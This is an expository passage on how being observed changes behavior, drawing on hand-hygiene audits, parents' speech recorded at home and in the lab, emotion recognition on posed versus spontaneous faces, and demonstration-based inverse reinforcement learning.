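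Greater care under observation can't explain the change of sign. As with the filmed bed, an observer might simply make people more careful, which would raise β and magnify a preference they already had. That could explain the whole rise from 0.20 to 1.27 in Taiwan, because both log-odds are positive. It can't explain the change from −0.39 to +0.61, or from −1.15 to +0.61 in the Taiwanese outpatient clinics, where greater care of this kind would have made staff skip hand cleaning more consistently.

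### What the subtraction assumes

The difference in log-odds between watched and unwatched hand cleaning isolates the audience's effect only if staff value cleaning their hands equally in both conditions. Matching makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the overt auditors in Taiwan chose their own hours. The two sets of observers must also score alike. The students relied on memory and earned $0.30 for each opportunity they reported. A missed opportunity is easier to overlook than a squirt of alcohol, so paying the students for every opportunity they reported may have made them more alert to misses than the unpaid auditors were.

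A harder problem is that people observed covertly still have an audience. A nurse whom a student secretly observes can still see the student, the patient and her colleagues. In Brazil, the system used electronic badges, and Casaroto and colleagues suspect that staff were uneasy about being monitored. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*, a review of automated systems, describes a burn center where the automatic system gave rates about 12 points below manual observation. But it warns that knowing about the system can change behavior too, even when there is no person behind the camera.

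Staff also sometimes identify covert observers. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, infection control staff described nurses who spot an auditor and warn the team on its rounds. Some hospitals brought in students as auditors, but ward staff worked out who they were after about a month. If some of the "unwatched" staff in Taiwan knew or suspected that someone was observing them, the true private log-odds are below 0.20 and the audience's share is above 1.07.

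A German study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), avoids some of these problems by recording throughout with the same dispensers, which report every press over Wi-Fi. On ten mornings, a student openly observed two rooms in a 16-bed intensive care unit. Staff in those rooms cleaned their hands an average of 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings, compared with 2.6 on other days. The neighboring rooms, where nobody was observing, averaged 3.1, so the student's presence may have affected staff there too, though that difference could be due to chance.

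The student recorded 70% compliance. Rahe and colleagues estimate that the unwatched rate was about 53%, which they get by reducing 70% by 24%. But dispenser use fell from 3.9 to 2.6, a drop of a third. Reducing 70% by a third would give about 47%, and the log-odds would again change sign, from +0.85 to −0.13. Both estimates assume that compliance is proportional to dispenser use.

Observation changed whether people cleaned their hands much more than how they did it. The average amount of alcohol per cleaning was 2.91 milliliters during observation and 2.81 at the same hours on other days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is limited but direct evidence that an audience affects what people do more than how they move, as seemed likely in the coffee video.

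### When an audience makes no difference

Not every hospital shows a gap. *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (Zand, Sanaei and colleagues, 2025) compared 776 overt and 1,780 covert observations in nine intensive care units in Shiraz, Iran. Compliance was 58.4% when an infection control supervisor introduced themselves and watched, and 60.3% when one of the unit's own nurses recorded it in secret. The audience term is about −0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

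Zand and colleagues didn't match their overt and covert samples. Nurses made up 74% of the overt sample and 49% of the covert one, and all the overt observation took place during the day. But the rates among nurses alone were also close, at 62.4% and 64.1%, so the mix of occupations can't fully explain why the overall rates were similar. Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff were used to being observed, or that they had spotted the covert observers. If staff were used to being observed, 58% is close to their rate in private. If they had spotted the covert observers, both rates are inflated and the private rate is unknown.

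The Iranian result is unusual. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), an expert review, lists three conditions that affect the size of the effect: how many opportunities there are, how low compliance is to begin with, and how easy it is to comply. The Taiwanese locations fit the second condition well. Outpatient clinics had the lowest covert compliance and the largest audience effect, while intensive care had the highest covert compliance and the smallest effect. Occupations fit it badly, because nurses and physicians had nearly the same covert rate but reacted very differently to being watched. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a larger effect in the better-performing units, and they consider the question open.

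Of the three conditions, ease is probably the most useful outside hospitals. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, so even a mild wish to look good can be enough to make someone do it. A camera should therefore affect whether someone makes the bed more than whether they cook dinner from scratch, unless the rewards for filming the dinner are much larger.

### Parents' speech in the laboratory and at home

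Homes have no auditors, and researchers can't easily observe families there in secret. The closest equivalent to the hospital studies is research on how much parents talk to babies, where the apparent effect of observation is even larger. In *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates*, by Oller, Griebel and colleagues (2019), parents on camera in a laboratory spoke to their babies more than 12 times a minute. In random segments of day-long audio recordings at home, parents spoke almost twice a minute while the baby was awake, about a sixth of the laboratory rate.

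Oller and colleagues suggest that parents in the laboratory had switched to a "teaching" mode, or perhaps adopted a style for the camera. But the sixfold difference doesn't isolate the effect of being watched, because several other things changed at the same time.

The laboratory and home recordings came from different families, nine in the laboratory set and twelve in the home set. The activities also differed, since a parent in a laboratory has little to do except play with the baby, while a parent at home also cooks, answers the phone and leaves the room. In the home recordings, parents said nothing to the baby in 31% of the five-minute segments when it was awake. Leaving out those segments raises the home rate to roughly 2.9 utterances a minute and reduces the sixfold difference to about fourfold.

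Parents who use a lot of baby talk in a laboratory may also just be doing what the researchers asked. The laboratory figure comes from sessions that the researchers had set aside for interaction. In another group of families in the same paper, they asked mothers to talk to the baby, talk to another adult, or stay silent.

The babies' sounds provide a rough check on the recorders. The babies made speech-like sounds a little more than 5 times a minute in the interactive laboratory sessions and 4.8 times a minute at home. If the home recorders had missed most of what was audible, the babies' rate should have fallen sharply along with the parents'. It was nearly the same in both places, so the parents did talk less at home.

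Bergelson, Amatuni and colleagues (2018), in *Day by day, hour by hour*, got much closer to isolating the camera's effect by recording the same 44 families on video one day and on audio another. For the video, the baby wore a hat or headband with two small cameras for an hour, another camera stood on a tripod in the corner, and the researchers left the house. For the audio, the baby wore a vest with a small recorder in the pocket for up to 16 hours. The families made both recordings when the babies were six months old and again at seven months. The researchers then counted the concrete nouns, such as "shoe" or "spoon", that the babies heard.

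The video hour contained 2.3 times as many nouns per minute as the audio day. In this comparison within the same families, the apparent effect is well under half of Oller and colleagues' figure, though they counted utterances rather than nouns. Mothers produced three times as many nouns per minute on video, and fathers only 1.1 times as many. The small difference for fathers may reflect schedules more than shyness, because filming took place during working hours on weekdays and about half of the videos contained no nouns from a father.

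In the most informative comparison, Bergelson and colleagues matched each family's video with the same hour of its daylong audio recording, because parents had chosen to film when the baby was likely to be alert. The video did not have more nouns than that hour of audio. Eight of the twelve measures did not differ significantly, and the other four, including the variety of nouns, were higher on the audio recording. The difference between playtime and the rest of the day apparently explains most of what had looked like a performance for the camera.

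Parents' style of speech still differed between video and audio. Questions contained 26% of the nouns on video, compared with 21% in the matching audio hour and 19% over the whole day. Plain statements contained 40% on video and about half on audio. Perhaps parents prompt a baby more when they expect someone to watch the response. They also talked about the equipment, and "hat" and "camera" were among the ten most common nouns on video. A program that learned from these video hours would overestimate how often parents quiz their babies, and might also overestimate how often families talk about hats.

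Because the families also knew about the audio recorder, the comparison measures only what a camera adds to a microphone, not whether recording itself changes how much parents talk. Bergelson and colleagues point out that they can't fully separate the effects of recording type and length, since no small camera could run all day. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, found that samples of a household's recorded days approach its full pattern of word use only slowly as more days are added. One hour can therefore be unrepresentative even if nobody is performing.

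A stronger study would match by activity as well as by time, comparing a filmed bath with an unfilmed one. Day-long recordings make this possible in principle. *When Do Caregivers Talk?* uses them to examine how adults' speech varies with activity and time of day, at home and in daycare.

### Do people get used to it?

Many researchers hope that people stop performing if the recording lasts long enough. *Does age moderate the influence of early life language experiences?*, a study of 107 British families, recorded each family for three full days and lists more natural behavior as an advantage of long recordings over short ones. There is surprisingly little good evidence for this, though it is plausible, since keeping up an act through three days of meals and tantrums would be exhausting.

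Tartari and colleagues mention unpublished data from six months of frequent hospital observation, which suggest that staff may get used to being observed after the third time. However, Casaroto and colleagues cite a study in which compliance rose during the first ten minutes of an audit and leveled off at about 95% once the auditors had stayed for more than 15. Staff have to notice an observer before they can react, which is also why the student auditors became less useful after a month, once staff had learned to recognize them.

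People can also get used to a device without getting used to a person. The German unit had its Wi-Fi dispensers for months before the study began, and staff still cleaned their hands more when the student came in. When the student left, dispenser use went straight back to its usual level. The most likely explanation is a difference in consequences, since a dispenser that never leads to a comment is easy to forget, while an auditor writes things down. If so, we shouldn't expect a vlogger to get used to her camera the way staff got used to the dispensers, even after years of filming, because every upload has consequences.

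The project that Raviv and colleagues describe offers the best opportunity to study the question in homes. They recorded video and audio in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Families could pause the system or have recordings deleted, and they asked for the deletion of only 297 hours, well under 1% of the footage by any count. That suggests they seldom regretted what the cameras recorded. They may still have remembered that the cameras were there, and paused the system beforehand or taken an argument into a bedroom, since the cameras covered only the main living areas.

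A baby changes so much between the first month and the twentieth that its parents' behavior would change anyway, so comparing those months wouldn't clearly show whether the parents had got used to being watched. Conversations between the adults might be a better guide. If they swore more and tidied less as the months passed, that would be decent evidence that they had. If nothing changed, the result would be hard to interpret, because the family might have relaxed on the first day or never relaxed at all.

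### The factory behind the name

The term "Hawthorne effect" comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where researchers studied productivity between 1924 and 1932. In the best-known version of the story, output rose whether they made the lighting brighter or dimmer, because the workers responded to the attention. In a later experiment, a small group of women assembled telephone relays in a separate room, and their output rose over several years as researchers changed their breaks and hours.

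Neither study is good evidence for the effect. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the lighting data and reported in 2011 that the dramatic pattern wasn't there, although they found subtler signs that workers may have responded to being studied. The company had changed the lights on Sundays, so comparing the days before and after a change also captured the usual difference between Saturday and Monday. In the relay room, the company began paying the women according to their small group's output, and it replaced two of the five partway through. These changes could have raised output even if no one had been watching.

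The hand-washing studies don't depend on the research at the Hawthorne Works factory, and they have a much better comparison than it did.

### Is unwatched behavior more authentic?

So far the unwatched rate has stood in for what staff privately want. A nurse who forgets to clean her hands at four in the morning, with an alarm sounding in the next room, could reasonably object. She doesn't want her patients to get infections, and she would have remembered if an auditor had been there. On her account, her watched behavior is the better evidence of her values, because she forgot only under the strain of a bad night.

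In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". A person's private preference is the one they would express without such pressure, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. In Kuran's account, what people say in public depends on their stake in the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of being true to themselves. The effect on reputation is close to what this discussion calls the audience payoff.

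Unwatched behavior doesn't necessarily show a private preference in Kuran's sense, because what someone does when alone can differ from what they privately prefer. If the nurse would say in an anonymous survey that staff should clean their hands every time, and mean it, her private preference matches what she does in front of the auditor. Kuran also argues that public pressure can change private preferences over time by limiting what people hear and think about. A nurse who began cleaning her hands to avoid criticism may now sincerely believe that she should.

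The objection also works arithmetically. Suppose the Taiwanese staff cared nothing for the auditors' opinion, but the sight of an auditor reminded them to clean their hands. When reminded, they did so 78% of the time. When unwatched, they noticed only 70% of the opportunities, and cleaned their hands at 78% of those:

unwatched compliance = 0.70 × 0.78 ≈ 55%

This reproduces the observed rates just as well as an audience term of 1.07 does. The private log-odds would then be 1.27 instead of 0.20, and subtracting the audience term would have removed a real preference. Forgetting also explains the Brazilian figures if staff noticed opportunities a little under 60% as often when unwatched as when watched. Unlike a change in β, forgetting can therefore produce a change of sign.

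There is some evidence that hospital staff fail to clean their hands because they forget. Tartari and colleagues describe a small wearable device that gave staff feedback on their use of alcohol rub. Compliance rose by as much as 104.5% with no auditor in the room, then returned to its starting level or lower when the feedback stopped. But a device that logs what each person does could also make them feel watched, so the feedback may have done more than remind them.

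Rahe and colleagues take the harsher view that staff knew exactly what to do and didn't do it when nobody was documenting it. Their main argument is that compliance dropped as soon as the observer left, but this doesn't establish their view, because compliance would also drop if the observer's presence had simply reminded staff to wash their hands. Their stronger evidence is that the student recorded 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. A student with a checklist should be about as good a reminder as a specialist with one, but the specialist's opinion matters more to staff. The two sets of figures come from different periods, which weakens the comparison.

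The Iranian data suggest that haste, too, is only part of the explanation. Under covert observation, the same busy staff cleaned their hands after 85.5% of possible exposures to body fluids, but before only 41.5% of contacts with a patient. Zand and colleagues think that staff put protecting themselves ahead of protecting patients, although a splash of blood also reminds people to clean their hands.

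The nurse's objection is therefore a good reason not to equate private wants with unwatched behavior, but a much weaker reason to rely on watched behavior instead. When an auditor is watching, a nurse who believes in the rule, one who had forgotten it and one who thinks it is a waste of time but fears a reprimand all wash their hands, so the auditor can't tell them apart. Unwatched behavior reflects mistakes as well as wants, but researchers can reduce the mistakes without reintroducing an audience by giving people more time, putting the dispenser within reach or reminding them privately.

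A wristband that vibrates at each opportunity to wash hands and sends no data to anyone would be a fairly clean test of whether the gap in Taiwan came from forgetting or from wanting to look good. If it came from forgetting, the wristband should raise unwatched compliance from 55% to nearly 78%. If it came from wanting to look good, compliance should stay near 55%. A result in between would show roughly how much each contributed. It would also be worth seeing who keeps the wristband on after the study ends, when nobody will know if they turn it off.

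## Emotion recognition on posed and spontaneous faces

Emotion recognition software is meant to infer what people feel from their faces, usually by choosing among happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Researchers have tested these programs on both posed expressions, which people make on request, and spontaneous ones. The comparison is useful because most of the programs were trained on posed expressions.

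### How researchers get the faces and the labels

Researchers get posed expressions by giving people instructions, sometimes very exact ones. In one method, the psychologist Paul Ekman had people wrinkle their nose, part their lips and pull their lower lip down, without telling them that the result was supposed to look like disgust. Other researchers name an emotion and ask people to pose it, or have them act out a scenario.

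To get spontaneous expressions, researchers provoke a reaction without telling people what face to make. Most show film clips. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) also lists jokes, insults, unpleasant smells and startles.

The correct label for a posed face is usually the emotion the person was told to show, so a man told to look afraid is labeled "fear" even if he doesn't feel it. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that scores on such faces can't measure how accurately people read emotions, because there is no matching emotion to read. The scores measure how much people agree on what a face looks like, and people agree strongly even about emoticons.

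*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions. Because the faces aren't of real people, a model's answers can only be checked against the experts' opinions.

Spontaneous faces do have a feeling behind them, but it is hard to establish which one. Researchers can assume that a sad film made people sad, but not everyone finds the same film sad. They can ask people afterwards, but people don't always know or admit what they felt. They can also have onlookers judge, but onlookers can judge only from the face.

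In a study from the late 1970s, the psychologist LaRusso asked viewers to judge whether a person on screen was expecting an electric shock. The experimenter knew the correct answer for certain. According to Dawel and colleagues, viewers with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than other viewers when the people on screen were posing, but better when the reactions were spontaneous. Someone who tested only posed faces would have wrongly concluded that viewers with paranoid schizophrenia were also worse at reading spontaneous reactions.

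### Two comparisons from 2020

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight programs on 937 short videos. In 467 of them, people followed a psychologist's instruction to portray one of the six emotions. The other 470 showed students reacting to scenes from films and television. The programs identified between 48% and 62% of the expressions correctly, while 14 human observers averaged 72%. The best two programs came close to the humans on posed faces, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

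The labels on the spontaneous clips were weak because the people who built that collection decided for themselves which emotion each clip showed. The mix of emotions was also lopsided, with 196 clips of happiness, 13 of fear and 3 of anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right on 42% of the spontaneous clips and 17% of the posed ones. If anything, this imbalance should have made the spontaneous set easier, so it doesn't explain why most programs did worse on it.

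Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) made a larger comparison, of nine posed databases and five spontaneous ones, in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. They labeled 3,812 videos with FACET, the most accurate of the eight programs, and had 124 people rate a sample of 162 of them.

| Measure | Posed | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that FACET labeled correctly | 70% | 45% |
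| Intensity, as people rated it from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Naturalness, as people rated it from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| FACET's score for closeness to the textbook expression | 51 | 34 |

People also recognized the posed expressions better than the spontaneous ones. Part of FACET's 25-point gap may come from the filming, since faces in the spontaneous videos tended to be smaller and to move more. Tilted heads and sideways movement were associated with lower accuracy.

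FACET's accuracy varied widely across the posed databases. It scored 97% on each of two databases whose makers had told people exactly which expression or facial movement to produce. It scored only 34% on GEMEP, in which actors performed emotional scenarios in their own way, even though viewers rated those performances as intense and natural. It did better on one of the spontaneous databases, at 58%. A posed face is therefore easy for software to read only if the performer follows the expected pattern.

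### A clear code that ordinary faces seldom follow

The expected pattern works as a signal to viewers. In Krumhuber and colleagues' analysis, raised cheeks and lip corners contributed most to identifying happiness, and a wrinkled nose and raised upper lip contributed most to identifying disgust. Someone who wants viewers to see disgust will exaggerate those features. Exaggeration can help a person learn a task from a demonstrator, but a program trained on exaggerated faces may depend on signals that are usually missing from spontaneous ones. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols that found that over 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six emotions don't match the textbook pattern.

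Even people posing emotions need help to produce the standard facial expressions. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed the intended emotions clearly when they worked from photographs of those expressions, but only happiness and surprise were clear when they worked from written scenarios.

High accuracy on posed faces can hide a program's dependence on the code. Suppose that 95% of posed faces and 25% of spontaneous ones follow the code, and that two programs correctly identify every face that does. For the rest, Program A guesses at random among six emotions, while Program B identifies half correctly. On average, Program A would score 95.8% on posed faces and Program B 97.5%, but on spontaneous faces they would score 37.5% and 62.5%.

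| Program | Posed faces | Spontaneous faces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 + 0.05 × 1/6 ≈ 96% | 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/6 ≈ 38% |
| B | 0.95 + 0.05 × 1/2 ≈ 98% | 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/2 ≈ 63% |

Program B is 25 points better on spontaneous faces and less than 2 points better on posed ones. A developer who tested both programs only on posed faces could easily attribute the small difference to chance and choose the worse program because it was cheaper.

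Dupré and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forerunner of the FACET software identified 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions, compared with 88% for people. On subtle expressions, people still identified 79%, but the software identified only 21%. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (2026) reports high accuracy even with only 5% of the training labels, but suggests that acted expressions made the task too easy to show how much its training method helped.

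Collecting pictures from the internet doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people pose for those too. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) took random samples from two popular collections of faces "in the wild" and judged 46.5% of the pictures from AffectNet and 35.3% of those from RAF-DB to be posed. These are rough estimates. Khan and Stinson counted a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised, although other researchers have found raised cheeks in both posed and spontaneous smiles. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a recognizable actor or a plain studio background.

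Researchers also use the word "spontaneous" loosely. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, applies it to a collection of YouTube videos in which people give their opinions. The speakers may have had no script, but they were addressing viewers.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

In 2026, programs built specifically to read expressions were still much less accurate on spontaneous faces than on posed ones. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five of them on children. Four of the five identified between 89% and 96% of posed studio portraits correctly. All five scored between 30% and 42% on spontaneous video of children watching cartoons and films, where answering "happy" every time would have scored 34%.

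Those tests also differed in ways other than spontaneity. The children in the videos moved and talked, the programs analyzed single frames, and all five programs had been trained mainly on adults. But a further experiment on still pictures suggests that the programs detected the right details and matched them to the wrong emotions. Hallmen and colleagues kept each program's internal description of a face and trained only a simple final step to turn it into an emotion. Accuracy on children the programs hadn't seen rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. The old final step had tended, for instance, to classify any open mouth as surprise. Retraining it on one collection of pictures of children didn't help with the others, so the new final step also seems to be specific to the kind of pictures it was trained on.

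The evidence is less direct for multimodal models, which are general-purpose language models that also accept pictures or video. They can do well on posed faces: EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarizes a test on NimStim, a standard posed set, in which GPT-4o scored 86%, Gemini 2.0 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Scores are much lower on more varied pictures. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 11,000 faces from four collections, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.6%.

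GPT-4o scored 22.9% in that test, 63 points lower than on NimStim, and GPT-5 did hardly better. It would be wrong to attribute this to spontaneity, because Zhang and colleagues found that both models tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry, and nearly half of AffectNet, one of the four collections, may be posed.

Results on video have other explanations as well. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models did worse than specialized classifiers. Gemini did better on emotions whose names are common in books (a correlation of 0.79 for English), which suggests that it had learned little about the rarer ones. One of the two test collections consists of film clips, so many of these faces were acted too. The *EmoS* (2026) researchers decided to use human annotators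 after Gemini 3 scored less than 70% on a pilot set with seven categories.

Newer models may well do better, but none of these benchmarks tests the same model on posed and spontaneous faces of the same people, filmed in the same way, with the people's own reports of what they felt. That comparison is needed to find out whether the gap has narrowed.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that shuffling the frames of a video made little difference to the models' accuracy. This is a serious weakness for spotting performances, because a model that ignores frame order can't use timing, which is one of the best clues. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* (Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki, 2019) found that posed and spontaneous smiles differ in how fast they appear and fade. Sensors that recorded facial muscle activity distinguished them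 with 94% accuracy, while untrained viewers did poorly.

### Unposed faces also send messages

Some psychologists would object that an audience influences almost all facial expressions. In Alan Fridlund's theory, which Khan and Stinson summarize, expressions are social tools that convey what a person wants others to believe or do. Even outside a posed dataset, a smile at an irritating boss is a poor guide to how the person feels.

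Some neurological evidence supports this view. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with one kind of brain damage who can smile on request but don't smile at something pleasant, and patients with another kind who smile at something pleasant but can't smile on request. Most people use the systems for voluntary and spontaneous expression together, so Dawel and colleagues think a pure display of feeling is rare.

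The students who watched film clips knew a camera was recording them, and some may have hidden their fear or laughed for the experimenter's benefit. FACET's 25-point gap between posed and spontaneous faces is therefore closer to the effect of asking for an expression than to the whole effect of an audience, which could be larger.

Faces can still reveal something about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, and people's reports of what they felt. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them, despite large differences between individuals. The older programs may have done badly on spontaneous faces partly because they searched for six textbook patterns in behavior that varies much more.

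A polite smile can also be good evidence of what someone wants. An employee who smiles at the boss probably does want to stay on good terms, so a program could identify that goal correctly even if it mistook the smile for happiness.

### From feelings to goals

The results apply most directly to programs that use faces to learn what people like. In a cooking video, the cook tastes the soup, closes her eyes and sighs to show viewers, who can't taste it, that it's good. A household robot that learned about enjoyment from such videos might see a man eat the same soup with a blank face and conclude that he doesn't care for it. The robot would underestimate how much most people enjoy their food, especially people who show little emotion.

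The parallel is much weaker for immediate goals, which, unlike feelings, usually leave a visible result, like the coffee in the vlogger's cup. Longer-term priorities are more like emotions, because a dataset's labels for them would often have to come from viewers. If annotators watch a woman make her bed on film and agree that she loves order, a model can score 100% by predicting their answer, even if she only made the bed for the video.

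Goals are easier to infer than emotions in one respect, because people act on them repeatedly, often when nobody is watching. If the man with the blank face makes the same soup on Thursday and again the week after, the robot can rely on that pattern instead of his expression.

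## Demonstrations made for a learner and performances made for viewers

Most of the audiences described so far make behavior harder to interpret, but an audience that is there to learn can make it easier. Ho and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner just washes their hands after handling the raw meat, while someone teaching a beginner makes a point of washing where the beginner can see it, to show that raw chicken mustn't touch the other food. A program would learn more about what matters in the task from watching the lesson than from watching someone make dinner, even though the teacher is acting for an audience.

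### Doing, observing and showing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) describes the difference with three formulas. The first is for a person who is only doing the task. This person follows the noisy-choice rule at each step, so the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

An observer who sees the path can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

belief in a goal = P(path | that goal, doing) × prior / sum of the same product over all the goals

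A person who is showing chooses a path by what the observer will conclude from it:

P(path | goal, showing) = (belief in the goal after that path)^α / sum of the same quantity over all the paths

The number α measures how consistently the person picks informative paths. When α = 0, the person chooses at random, and when α is very large, they always take the path that best reveals the goal.

Suppose a man walks across a park to either a café or a boathouse. An observer who thinks both destinations are equally likely sees only the first part of his walk. The man can take the main avenue, a side path that bends toward the café, or the top of a high wall that leads toward the boathouse.

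| Path | Probability if he wants the café | Probability if he wants the boathouse | Observer's belief in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: main avenue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b: side path | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| c: top of the wall | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If he wants the café and is simply going there, the observer's average belief in the café is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59

If he is showing the observer where he is going, with α = 1, his chances of taking the three paths are proportional to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13, and the average belief rises to 0.62. The gain is small because he still takes the uninformative avenue a third of the time. With a much higher α, he would take the side path nearly every time, and the average would approach 0.80.

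Now suppose he is filming for viewers who like to see people balance on walls. Wherever he is going, he takes the wall 80% of the time and each of the other paths 10% of the time. The observer's average belief in the correct destination falls to 0.29 if he wants the café and is 0.71 if he wants the boathouse, but the higher figure is only luck, because he takes the wall just as often in both cases. The two figures average 0.50, no better than a guess. His route doesn't depend on his destination, but an observer who doesn't know about the viewers will still be 80% sure he wants the boathouse whenever he takes the wall.

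### Two experiments on a grid

Ho and colleagues tested the showing model with 60 people, who moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two equally short routes led to one of the goals: right and then up, or up and then right. Someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also start by going right, so the model predicts that a person showing a partner the first goal will start by going up.

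Across the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. The route is informative even after someone reaches a goal because, under the noisy-choice rule, people make mistakes, so they might have been aiming for the neighboring goal. A route that stays away from the neighbor makes it less likely that they were.

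The model of teaching predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved on their way to it more often, in 0.83 trials on average compared with 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that they swerved to signal a move directly toward the goal.

The second experiment, also with 60 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or subtracted two points per step, so there were eight possible rules. The demonstrators knew the rule. Those in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count toward their own bonus.

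People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to walk on several safe colors, and some looped back and forth between them. The people showing the task returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. A loop over two safe colors is strong evidence that both are safe, even though it looks like wasted effort. The model predicts such loops when extra steps carry little penalty, and on this grid a step onto a safe tile carried none. People would probably loop less when extra steps are tiring, such as when teaching a partner to carry a sofa upstairs.

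Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which treated every path as ordinary behavior rather than as teaching. It recovered the true values of the tiles more accurately from the people who were showing, and the same was true of paths that the two models had generated. This is the clearest case in which an audience improves the evidence.

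Human observers benefited too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed 464 demonstrations from the tile task to a new group of people, who judged which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did.

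### Why efficient behavior can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that robot designers should expect people to depart from expert behavior to teach. For example, efficiently making a cup of coffee is a bad way to teach a robot about coffee, because it doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Neither gets anything extra for communicating, but the person still has a reason to teach, because a robot that understands the reward will earn more of it for both.

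In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90 of them. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each.

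Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each in the first round therefore loses the person 0.02 in that round but gains them 4.1 in the second.

This sacrifice is worthwhile when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Over both rounds, making one of each brings 1 + 50 = 51, and making only staples brings (2 + 90) × (1 − θ). The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, which is the lower limit, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92. Between those limits the person should make one of each, while an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. An observer who took the choice literally would think the person valued the two items equally.

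Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach did better than expert demonstrations on all three of their measures. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstration included visits to both good places. Similarly, someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't reveal that she also likes tea unless she is trying to tell you what to buy.

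The prediction is about experienced users, who know that a robot is learning from them and have some idea of how it learns. It also assumes that the person and the robot share a reward. Most people in online videos don't know that a robot might learn from them, and they gain nothing if it makes the right number of staples.

### Mistaking a person for a teacher

If some people teach and others just do the task, a robot's designer has to decide how the robot should interpret them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare the two possible mistakes. They call people literal if those people are only doing the task, and pedagogic if they are choosing their actions to teach. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

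In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

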